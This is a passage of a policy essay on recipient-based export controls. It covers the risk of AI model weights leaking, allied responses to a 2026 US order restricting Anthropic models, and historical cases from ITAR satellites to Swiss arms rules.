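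Governments can also still control the next model, as long as its developer has not published it. Most people will use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them, because they don't own suitable computers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act, and recommends that governments drop export controls that do not achieve their aims. These firms can refuse suspicious customers, much as Anthropic can for its own models, but they cannot stop a capable intelligence agency from downloading the weights and running the model itself.

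### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that n organisations are allowed to hold the secret weights of an advanced model, and that each has a probability p of leaking them in any one year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2%, that comes to:

- 1 holder: 2%
- 18 holders: 1 − 0.98^18 ≈ 30%
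- 100 holders: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. The figure of 18 holders comes from the number of favoured partners in the AI Diffusion Rule, though many companies in each country could have held weights under it. With 18 holders, the cumulative chance of a leak passes 50% by the end of the second year.

Better security can make up for a larger group, but it has to be much better. To keep 100 holders at the same 30% risk as 18, each would need a yearly probability of about 0.36%, less than a fifth of the original.

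The formula treats all holders as equally risky, which they are not. If 17 careful holders each have a 0.5% probability of a leak and one careless holder has a 25% probability, the chance of at least one leak is 31%. That is almost the same as before, but nearly all of the risk comes from the careless holder, and excluding it would cut the risk to 8%. This is a good argument for choosing recipients by the quality of their security, provided officials can tell which one is careless.

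The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If all 18 holders rely on the same security software, a thief who finds a flaw in it may be able to steal from several at once. For the same p, leaks would then happen less often but involve more holders, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one. A determined foreign government could instead increase the risk, because attacking every holder until it gets in somewhere would raise p. The formula also leaves out theft from the developer.

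### Why one leak matters more for weights than for chips

For chips, the formula again gives an 87% chance that at least one of 100 holders leaks, but a leak does much less harm. Suppose each holder has 1,000 chips and loses all of them if it leaks. On average two holders leak each year, so the excluded country gets 2,000 of the 100,000 chips and has to repeat the smuggling to get more.

A single leak of a model's weights gives the recipient the whole model, which they can copy as often as they like. Just Security notes that someone who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, change it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor. Chip controls would still limit how widely the recipient could use it.

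Hosted access differs because it has many more users. If a model has a million accounts, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of belonging to an excluded user, it is practically certain that at least one does, and the provider has no realistic chance of keeping the number at zero. But each excluded user gets only what they can extract before the provider notices and closes the account. Distillation is the exception, because a company that has trained its own model on the answers keeps that model after losing access.

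### Why delay can be worth having

Even if a technology will almost certainly leak eventually, a government may have good reason to restrict it, because the excluded country gets it later. American export controls did not prevent Huawei from developing its Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023, which Chatham House treats as a failure of the controls, but they may have delayed it. Similarly, Wrubel describes stolen technology as saving the Soviet Union decades of development in some fields, which suggests that a tighter embargo might have made it wait much longer.

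For AI, the useful delay is short. If a closed model has 18 outside holders, each with a 2% yearly risk of leaking the weights, and an equally good open-weight model will appear in six months, the chance of a leak before then is about 17%. In the other 83% of cases, the weights stay secret for as long as secrecy is useful. With 100 holders, the chance of an early leak is 64%, so the rule would more often fall short of the full delay.

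Just Security questions a broader assumption in American policy, that a country can keep its technological lead by controlling access to what others need. Delay is a more modest aim, since it only requires the United States to do something useful with the extra months, not to stay ahead forever.

If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it during those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Cody reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the June order. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A six-month delay does little for a hospital that takes a year to update its computers. While it lasted, the June order did defenders more harm than good, because it also took Anthropic's best models away from the people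 doing the repairs.

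## What recipient-based rules cost in relations with allies and rivals

The power to refuse an export also affects buyers who have never been refused. A friendly buyer knows that a licence may come late, or that a new US administration may change the rules. It can protect itself by buying elsewhere or building its own supply.

Whether the risk of a licence delay leads a buyer to choose a non-American supplier depends largely on price. Suppose a Spanish satellite operator can buy an American satellite for $200 million or an equally good European one for $210 million. If the American export licence came a year late, the operator would lose $50 million in revenue. The European satellite costs an extra $10 million, so it is the better choice once the chance of a delay exceeds 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If the European satellite cost $260 million, the operator would stay with the American supplier even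 if a delay were certain.

### Communications satellites under the ITAR

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed just after lift-off. Loral's engineers helped review the accident, and many members of Congress came to believe that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, which share technology with ballistic missiles. Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's control to the US Munitions List in March 1999, so no president could reverse the change alone.

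The worry was China, but exports to allies now needed arms licenses too. An American manufacturer needed the State Department's approval to sell a satellite to a British operator, and a European satellite with a controlled American part could not go to a Chinese launch site without American consent.

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites that it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no ITAR-controlled parts. Customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets without US approval. China launched one for its own use, ChinaSat 6B, in 2007. The American control had helped to create foreign availability by giving a European company a reason to design a product without controlled parts.

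The "ITAR-free" label was wrong, however, even though Thales Alenia Space had a strong commercial reason to avoid controlled American parts. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges over unlicensed exports, including parts for these satellites, and Thales Alenia Space dropped the product line.

American manufacturers lost market share after 1999, but estimates of how much vary widely. One often-quoted estimate is that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008. Another is that it fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, a period that includes four years before the rule changed. Customers ordered only about twenty large communications satellites a year worldwide, so five contracts could shift the share by 25 percentage points.

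Estimates of lost sales differ just as much. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body that wanted looser rules, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. A later Commerce Department survey of companies put it at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion between 2009 and 2012. Per year, that comes to:

- Trade body: $21 billion ÷ 11 years ≈ $1.9 billion
- Commerce Department: $1–2 billion ÷ 4 years ≈ $0.25–0.5 billion

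The survey's figure may be too low, since a company can't report losing a sale to a customer who never asked for a quote. The trade body's figure is probably too high if it blames the rule for most of the lost market share. European manufacturers were improving anyway, and Space Systems/Loral was winning many orders again around 2010, while the rule was still in force.

In January 2013 Congress let the president move satellites off the Munitions List, and most commercial ones returned to the Commerce Department's control in November 2014. Congress kept the ban on exporting them to China, while close allies could now receive many satellites and parts under a licence exception. The rules therefore depended more on the recipient than before. Much of the earlier damage to trade with allies had come from treating them too much like other countries. The reform's effect on sales is hard to measure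 because the market soon shifted towards large networks of small satellites.

### GPS and Galileo

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and offers its civilian signal free worldwide. Until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the military kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after it stopped degrading the signal.

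European governments built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States never cut Europe off from GPS. EU budgets set aside more than €19 billion for satellite navigation, with about €3.4 billion in 2007–2013, €7 billion in 2014–2020 and €9 billion in 2021–2027. The total also covers a smaller system that makes GPS more accurate. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, 17 years after EU governments first backed the project.

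Fear of losing GPS was only one of Europe's motives for building Galileo. European companies wanted a share of the market for navigation equipment, and some users wanted a civilian operator that would guarantee its service. More satellites also improve coverage in cities and in the far north. We therefore can't count the whole €19 billion as a cost of American control. But the United States had already improved the free GPS signal when EU governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, so a better signal alone did not persuade them to rely on GPS.

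American officials at first opposed Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, partly because an enemy could use it if the United States jammed GPS. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed on signals that would let the United States jam Galileo's civilian service in a war zone without disrupting GPS's military signals. The United States lost its exclusive control but kept a working partnership, and phones now use both systems, each as a backup for the other.

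The EU then applied a recipient-based rule to Britain. Galileo has an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, and after Brexit the EU barred British companies from working on Galileo's secure parts. Britain, which had helped pay for Galileo, resented the exclusion and spent £92 million studying a system of its own. It dropped the idea as too expensive in 2020, when estimates of the cost had reached £3–5 billion.

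### What allied leaders said about the June 2026 order

Allied leaders reacted within days to the June 2026 order that barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave one of the mildest responses. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and Carney already wanted to double exports to other countries within a decade.

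French President Emmanuel Macron was harsher, telling the G7 summit that the American reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Grenada Chronicle's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). He also called the order a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. Macron wanted both access to the American models and independence from them. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners".

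The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Henna Virkkunen, its digital chief, repeated her 2025 argument against the chip tiers, that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

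The Commission complained that the order was discriminatory. It did treat Europeans worse than Americans, but it treated a French hospital the same as a Russian one. The Commission and Macron both objected to this failure to distinguish allies from rivals, and were in effect asking for a rule that favoured allies.

Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mainly about defence. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) quotes him as saying that the central question for national security was "a question of our AI capability". Al Carns, an MP, complained that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain's own regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

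Many other politicians called for European AI, including the French presidential candidates Bruno Retailleau and Gabriel Attal, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands (Shamir 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Politicians seeking election can call for it without having to fund it.

### Money and contracts after the order

Several of the largest spending plans came before the order. The Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days earlier. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but Nolan reports that the Commission had not confirmed how to finance it. Nolan also reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Carney launched Canada's $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown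 to 2008 financial crisis*.

The French company Mistral AI, Europe's leading developer of large models, raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, as it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. This looks like a result of the order, but four days after it Mistral was already reported to be in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. At June's exchange rate of about $1.16 to the euro, the final deal was:

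- Money raised: €3 billion × 1.16 ≈ $3.5 billion
- Valuation: €21 billion × 1.16 ≈ $24.4 billion

Mistral raised the amount already under discussion, at a valuation about 5% higher. The order may have helped the company close the deal or get a slightly better price, but it probably did not start the talks. Samsung, a South Korean company, led the investment, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026), so even Europe's best-known alternative relies partly on foreign money.

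France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, for processing large amounts of data (GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Nothing published connects the decision to the order, and intelligence agencies usually take much longer than a few weeks to choose a supplier.

European officials also kept trying to get access to American models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September that they had succeeded. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU's AI Office, described an EU cybersecurity plan as a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing trusted users, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

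There is therefore little evidence so far that the order moved large sums away from American AI. But six months is a short time, given that Galileo took 17 years to produce a service. Budgets and contracts from 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence.

### Why most countries cannot build their own frontier AI

About 46 countries are putting public money into some 135 "sovereign AI" projects, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*. Sovereign AI can mean anything from training a leading model at home to running someone else's model on a domestic server. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on course to develop frontier models independently.

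Cost is the main obstacle to a country buying a large AI cluster. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs an estimated $3–5 billion and needs an estimated 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. The country would also have to keep replacing the cluster, because the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, if a frontier training run cost $100 million today, a frontier run two years later would cost about $1.2 billion.

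Many national projects also rely on the country they are meant to provide independence from. About 70% of the projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that moves its data from an American cloud company to a national data centre full of American chips then depends on American chip suppliers instead.

Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, as some do for energy and weapons. The supplier would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt some of their users and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. With such a guarantee in June, Britain might have received advance notice and kept access to Mythos 5 for the people defending its power grid.

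Their own account of GPS raises a difficulty. They argue that Europe built Galileo because no assurance from the state that controls a system is fully credible, and they think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models. A guarantee against American export controls would be hard to enforce if a president decided that national security required breaking it.

They partly answer this by combining guarantees with a fallback. A country could store the weights of an open-weight model and keep enough computing power to run it, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. If it lost access to Fable 5, its hospitals and security agencies would still have a weaker model. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, this could replace some dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, though only for future versions.

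Some European experts want a large joint investment in European models, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). For small countries, the costs favour the second approach. The choice is less clear for the EU as a whole, since it was willing to spend billions on Galileo when it could have used GPS for free.

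### China's answer to the affiliates rule

A rival that depends on American technology has similar reasons to replace it, but it can also retaliate. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they together held at least 50%. A subsidiary owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another was therefore covered. In Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade scholar who advises China's Ministry of Commerce, says the change raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

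Ten days later China announced new controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It already restricted exports of some of these metals, but the new rules also covered certain products made abroad if Chinese rare-earth materials accounted for 0.1% or more of their value. A listed product worth $1,000 could therefore need a Chinese licence to move from Japan to Germany because it contained $1 of these materials. China also adopted its own 50% ownership rule.

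After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, the two governments suspended these measures until November 2026. China therefore won a pause in an American control by threatening supplies that American companies needed.

Allies suffered too. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, on 30 September. Cui blames American pressure and the affiliates rule, while the Dutch government cited problems with the company's management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of basic chips.

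### Copying or long planning?

Much of China's response in October 2025 resembled existing American rules. Since 1959, the United States has claimed control over some foreign products made with its technology, and it has claimed control over foreign products with American parts for even longer. Cui cites the American analyst Paul Triolo, who found a US precedent for most of the Chinese measures.

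An American official complained to the Financial Times that China could not have written such complex rules in two weeks and must have used the affiliates rule as an excuse. Cui largely agrees that China had prepared its powers long before September 2025. The Communist Party called in 2019 for Chinese law to apply more widely abroad, the Export Control Law of 2020 gave this a legal basis, and regulations in force since December 2024 let the ministry control foreign-made goods. But China probably added its ownership rule in response to the American one, which it closely matched.

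China could have planned its export controls for years and still have copied American ones. Cui describes how Chinese scholars have studied American sanctions since the 1990s and how Chinese companies have suffered under them. Without the American example, China would probably still have developed some form of export control, as most large exporters do, but perhaps not one that reached so far into other countries' trade.

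Cui also argues that China's system is fairer because it does not sort countries into groups. The October rare-earth rules named no target country. Rush Doshi, an American specialist on China, considered them an escalation because they could affect sales worldwide. Cui asks in reply whether Americans would prefer China to exempt low-risk countries and refuse high-risk ones, as the United States does.

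China had already singled out the United States in December 2024, when it banned exports of dual-use items to American military users and said it would generally refuse licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony there. By October 2025, its list of foreign entities that may not receive dual-use items had 82 names, 74 American and eight Taiwanese, though it had lifted or suspended its measures against 28 of the American entities.

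In 2026 China targeted two American allies. On 6 January it restricted dual-use exports that might strengthen Japan's military, and on 24 February it named 40 Japanese organisations, as *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* describes (Jiang and Xiong, 2026). Twenty of them, including major defence manufacturers, may not receive any Chinese dual-use items without special permission. The other 20 are on a watch list because China could not verify how they used its goods. Suppliers to organisations on the watch list must apply for an individual licence, provide a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. China's commerce ministry has no deadline for deciding on these applications.

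On 24 July China also banned dual-use exports to 14 European companies and research institutions. The ministry called the ban a reciprocal response to the EU, which had just put 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities on its sanctions list, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

The European case looks like retaliation, even in the number of names. The Japanese case fits that explanation less well, because it followed a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, and China's stated aim was to limit Japan's military power. China is therefore likely to use such controls for its own purposes even if the United States shows restraint. American restraint might still reduce the number of retaliatory measures and make it harder for China to justify the rest. The draft technology catalogue of October 2026 names no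 target country, which suggests that China still sees some value in neutral wording.

### When privileged access binds allies

Defenders of recipient-based rules can reply that privileges also hold allies together. Britain and Australia strengthened their export controls to qualify for the AUKUS exemption, and Israel reformed its own when it wanted American technology again. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as one condition of getting American chips. The United States has also formed Pax Silica, an alliance on chip supply and AI whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India.

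In these cases the partner got something valuable that it could not easily replace. The satellite operators had European alternatives at a similar price, so American licensing drove some of them away. GPS was much harder to replace, but the EU was rich enough to do it and had other reasons to try. Frontier AI is currently more like the F-35 than a communications satellite, because allies may dislike the conditions but have nothing as good to switch to.

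That gives the United States considerable leverage for now. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school whom Nolan quotes, warns that using it unilaterally could encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. The danger is greatest if good behaviour doesn't protect allies from restrictions, as under the June order, which applied regardless of an ally's export laws or record of protecting secrets.

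At the G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition on AI rules. Canada was receptive, but the leaders made no binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Allies would have more reason to stay in such a coalition if they could not suddenly lose access to AI. Otherwise, a country could align its export controls with Washington's and turn down Chinese suppliers, yet still have to pay for a fallback in case it was cut off.

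## Who may decide, and whether unequal treatment is legitimate

To judge whether a refusal was legitimate, it helps to ask whether the decider has the authority to refuse, whether the criteria are defensible and officials apply them evenly, and whether those affected can learn the reasons and appeal. Anger is a poor guide, since a government can resent losing something it should never have had, and an ally may put up with an unfair decision because it needs the next shipment.

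Suppose German officials refuse to let a company sell a fermenter to a Pakistani vaccine institute. German law gives them authority over the country's exports, and preventing biological weapons is a defensible aim. But if they approved the same machine for an Indian institute with weaker security, they applied their standard unevenly. And if they didn't tell the Pakistani institute why they refused, it can't correct a mistake in their file.

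### The case for treating countries differently

Countries differ in what they do with the things they buy. In the 1980s, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Foreign companies, mostly unwitting, were also found to be helping Iraq build its chemical industry. Australia describes what followed in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of governments' views on export controls. In August 1984, Australia restricted exports of eight chemicals that Iraq was seeking, and fourteen other countries adopted similar controls. Iraq still obtained such chemicals, partly by shopping around among countries with different rules. In June 1985, the fifteen countries met to align their lists and formed the Australia Group, a supplier regime for chemical and biological items.

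Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Under a rule that treated all buyers alike, suppliers would have had to either sell it to Iraq or refuse it to every ink manufacturer.

A supplier also shares responsibility for uses it can foresee. Under international law, a state can be responsible for knowingly helping another commit a wrongful act. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to maintain effective export controls to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A government could hardly meet that obligation if it ignored differences between buyers.

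Friendship between countries can be a good reason to supply weapons. The UN Charter recognises a right of collective self-defence, and a country that arms an ally against invasion wants the ally to be stronger than the invader. Friendship is a weaker reason for deciding who may buy a fermenter or a computer chip for civilian use. For such sales, the supplier mainly needs to know whether the buyer will misuse the item or let someone else have it, and some friendly countries are careless about this.

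### What excluded countries object to

Pakistan's statement to the United Nations makes the most detailed case against supplier regimes. Countries that join the treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons accept obligations, and in return the treaties recognise their right to peaceful technology. But only the chemical weapons treaty specifies which goods to control, so groups of suppliers have written their own lists, and a country outside the groups is subject to lists it had no part in writing. Egypt similarly complains that the regimes lack transparency and do not necessarily reflect the common interest of UN members.

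The regimes do not legally bind outsiders, but their lists affect what outsiders can buy, and some countries cannot realistically join. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as open on a "global and non-discriminatory basis", but an applicant must produce or export arms or industrial equipment. A country that only imports controlled goods therefore can't vote on them, however responsible it is.

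Pakistan also accuses suppliers of refusing basic goods for health, safety and education on political or commercial grounds. Australia replies that there is no evidence that cooperation in the regimes has ever led a supplier to refuse an export for peaceful purposes. Outsiders can't easily test either claim, because governments usually share details of refusals with one another in confidence.

The United States says that export controls apply to 1% or less of world trade, and that officials have refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications over the decades. But a low average can hide a high refusal rate for a few countries. Suppose officials refuse 400 of 10,000 applications, an overall rate of 4%. If 300 of those refusals fall on a group of countries that account for only 500 applications, that group's rate is 60%. The figures also leave out buyers who never ask because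 they expect a refusal.

Cuba gives more specific evidence. It says that suppliers including the German companies Sartorius and Merck stopped shipments in 2020, and that it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for developing Covid-19 vaccines. It puts the cost to its health sector at $198.3 million from April to December that year, though the Cuban government has an interest in a high figure. Cuba also blames the American embargo, which other members of the supplier regimes do not have to join. Its losses are therefore a better argument against American control of foreign-made goods than against supplier regimes in general.

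Not all developing countries object. The Philippines says it does not consider the regimes an undue restriction. It based much of its own control list on the European Union's and regards export controls as an exercise of its sovereignty.

### China's resolutions at the United Nations

China turned these complaints into a General Assembly resolution with the same title as the 2022 report. The UN General Assembly (2021) adopted it in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Another 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. That was a clear majority of the yes and no votes, but only 40% of all members supported the resolution.

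The Assembly adopted further versions in 2022, 2024 and December 2026. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said after the latest vote that the resolution had again passed with strong support, but he gave no figures. He also said that building a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular and that the rapid development of AI and other new technologies was widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

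The resolution is milder than the debate around it and is not legally binding. The version adopted by the UN General Assembly (2024) expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions", especially on developing countries, and says that control arrangements should be transparent and inclusive. It also says that countries should not abuse the right to peaceful technology to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it urges governments to keep talking and perhaps write guiding principles.

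The complaint about exclusive clubs may be sound, but some of the sponsors lack credibility because they still take part in the practice they criticise. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists Russia among the 27 co-sponsors of the first resolution, and Russia belongs to Wassenaar, where it has obstructed new members. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, and in 2026 it cut off 20 Japanese organisations from its own dual-use goods.

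China and Pakistan have proposed remedies that go further than the resolution. China suggested exploring a universal regime in which exporters, importers and users would discuss common lists. Pakistan wants a UN-based body to review refusals. The United States objects that such a body would replace national decisions with multilateral ones. Australia warns that suppliers would share less sensitive information if they had to share it with every country, including those seeking banned weapons, and that cautious officials would then refuse more exports.

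A UN panel might be no less political than a national ministry. Lewis recalls hints during the Wassenaar talks that some governments might use a veto to block American sales to Taiwan or Israel in order to please China or Arab states. As a modest alternative, each government could publish anonymised refusals that give the country, the type of item and the reason. That would protect most secrets and let outsiders check whether Pakistan or Australia is right.

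### India from target to member

India is the best test of whether suppliers apply their criteria evenly, because they changed how they treated it while it kept its nuclear weapons. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After India tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions and put many Indian organisations on its Entity List.

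In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India had promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its pause in nuclear testing and follow the group's export rules. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China has opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

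Pakistan calls the exemption for "one specific country" a glaring double standard. It argues that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for weapons. Here is an invented example of how this could work:

- A country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year, and its power stations use 400. It has 100 tonnes left for weapons.
- Suppliers let it import 400 tonnes for the power stations. It can now use all 500 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons.

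India may not have done what the calculation shows was possible. Indian power stations were short of fuel in 2008, so at least some of the imports probably went into generating more electricity.

India and Pakistan differed in relevant ways. India had tightened its export laws in 2005 and had a fairly good record of keeping nuclear technology from other countries, while the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold such technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But India was also a large market for reactors, and Washington wanted it as a counterweight to China. Israel is a closer American partner and is also outside the treaty, but it never received an exemption, so friendship alone does not explain India's.

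In 2008 the suppliers wrote an exemption for India rather than announcing conditions for any country outside the treaty and judging India against them. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, drafted general commitments for applicants outside the treaty, but the members did not agree on them. Treating India better than Pakistan was defensible in 2008, given their export records, but Pakistan still had no published standard to work towards.

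### Rules based on conduct

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is meant to supply such a standard for conventional weapons. It has more than 110 parties, including Britain, France, Germany and China. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. Russia and India never signed.

Article 6 prohibits some transfers outright. A government may not approve a sale that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations, or if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If article 6 does not prohibit the sale, article 7 requires an "objective and non-discriminatory" assessment of whether the weapons could undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The government must consider ways to reduce the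 danger, and refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains.

The European Union has had eight legally binding criteria for arms exports since 2008. They cover international obligations, human rights and humanitarian law, conflict inside the buyer's country, regional stability, the security of EU members and their allies, the buyer's international behaviour, the risk of diversion, and whether the buyer can afford the weapons without harming its development. A member state must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law.

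Even the eight criteria do not fully separate conduct from friendship, because one of them concerns the security of "friendly and allied countries". But friendship alone cannot exempt a buyer from the humanitarian-law criterion. The criteria would have little value if governments applied them only to buyers they already distrusted.

### F-35 parts for Israel

Britain kept similar criteria after leaving the EU, and in September 2024 it applied them to Israel. Ministers concluded there was a clear risk that Israel might use some British exports to commit serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza, so they suspended about 30 of some 350 licences.

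The British government made an exception for F-35 fighter parts. British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value, and many of their parts go into a shared international pool of spares that Israel also draws from. The government stopped direct shipments to Israel but let companies keep supplying the pool. It accepted that Israel might use its F-35s to violate humanitarian law, but said it could not cut off Israel alone without disrupting the whole fleet, weakening NATO and damaging American confidence in Britain.

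Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court in London to declare the exception unlawful. The court dismissed the case on 30 June 2025. The judges declined to decide whether the exception broke the Arms Trade Treaty, which Parliament had not made part of domestic law. They thought the real issue was whether Britain had to leave a defence programme that ministers considered vital, and that this was a decision for ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November.

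The criteria still had some effect. Britain suspended licences for a friendly country, ministers had to explain the F-35 exception in public, and opponents could challenge the explanation in court. In an earlier case, in 2019, the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether it had already broken humanitarian law in Yemen. Ministers then made the assessment, called the possible violations isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020. British courts have been more willing to make the government consider a friendly country's conduct than to overrule the government's conclusion.

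Dutch judges were stricter. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because it found a clear risk of serious violations. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the government, not the judges, should have made that assessment. It gave the government six weeks to reconsider the licence and kept the ban in place in the meantime. The two allied countries reached different results on the same aircraft under much the same criterion, mainly because their courts took different views of their own role.

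### Switzerland's equal treatment of Russia and Ukraine

Switzerland is neutral and avoids choosing between warring countries. The Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral state that restricts private arms exports to apply the restrictions equally to both sides. Swiss law also prohibited arms exports to countries in an international armed conflict, and buyers generally had to promise not to pass Swiss weapons on without consent.

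After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns. It also stopped Denmark from sending Swiss-made armoured vehicles. The same ban applied to Russia, but Russia was not relying on Swiss arms, so treating the two countries equally hurt only Ukraine.

Refusing arms to both sides of a conflict can favour whichever side already has more, as the embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia also did in the 1990s. Bosnian Serb forces had inherited many of the Yugoslav army's weapons, while the Bosnian government had few. Lewis blames a "mindless embargo" for leaving Muslims at Srebrenica defenceless against better-armed Serbs.

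Swiss neutrality also had a commercial cost. The German company Rheinmetall set up a new production line for Gepard ammunition in Germany, so that Berlin no longer needed Swiss consent. Swiss arms exports fell from 955 million francs in 2022 to 665 million in 2024. Some of that fall was unrelated to Ukraine, since the 2022 total included large deliveries to Qatar before the football World Cup.

On 19 December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to loosen Swiss arms export law. Companies could generally sell arms to 25 mostly Western countries even if those countries were at war, and buyers would usually be free to pass the arms on. The government could still intervene to protect Swiss neutrality or security. Ukraine was not one of the 25, so it could not buy directly. Opponents said they would seek a referendum, which needs 50,000 signatures and would put the change to a national vote before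 it took effect.

The change would replace equal treatment with a list of trusted countries. Switzerland would become more useful to those countries, but it would have to justify its choice of them. The old rule gave Ukraine a clear reason for the refusal that did not depend on Switzerland's opinion of Ukraine. Many people still considered the result unjust, even though the rule was open and even-handed.

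### The procedure behind the June 2026 order

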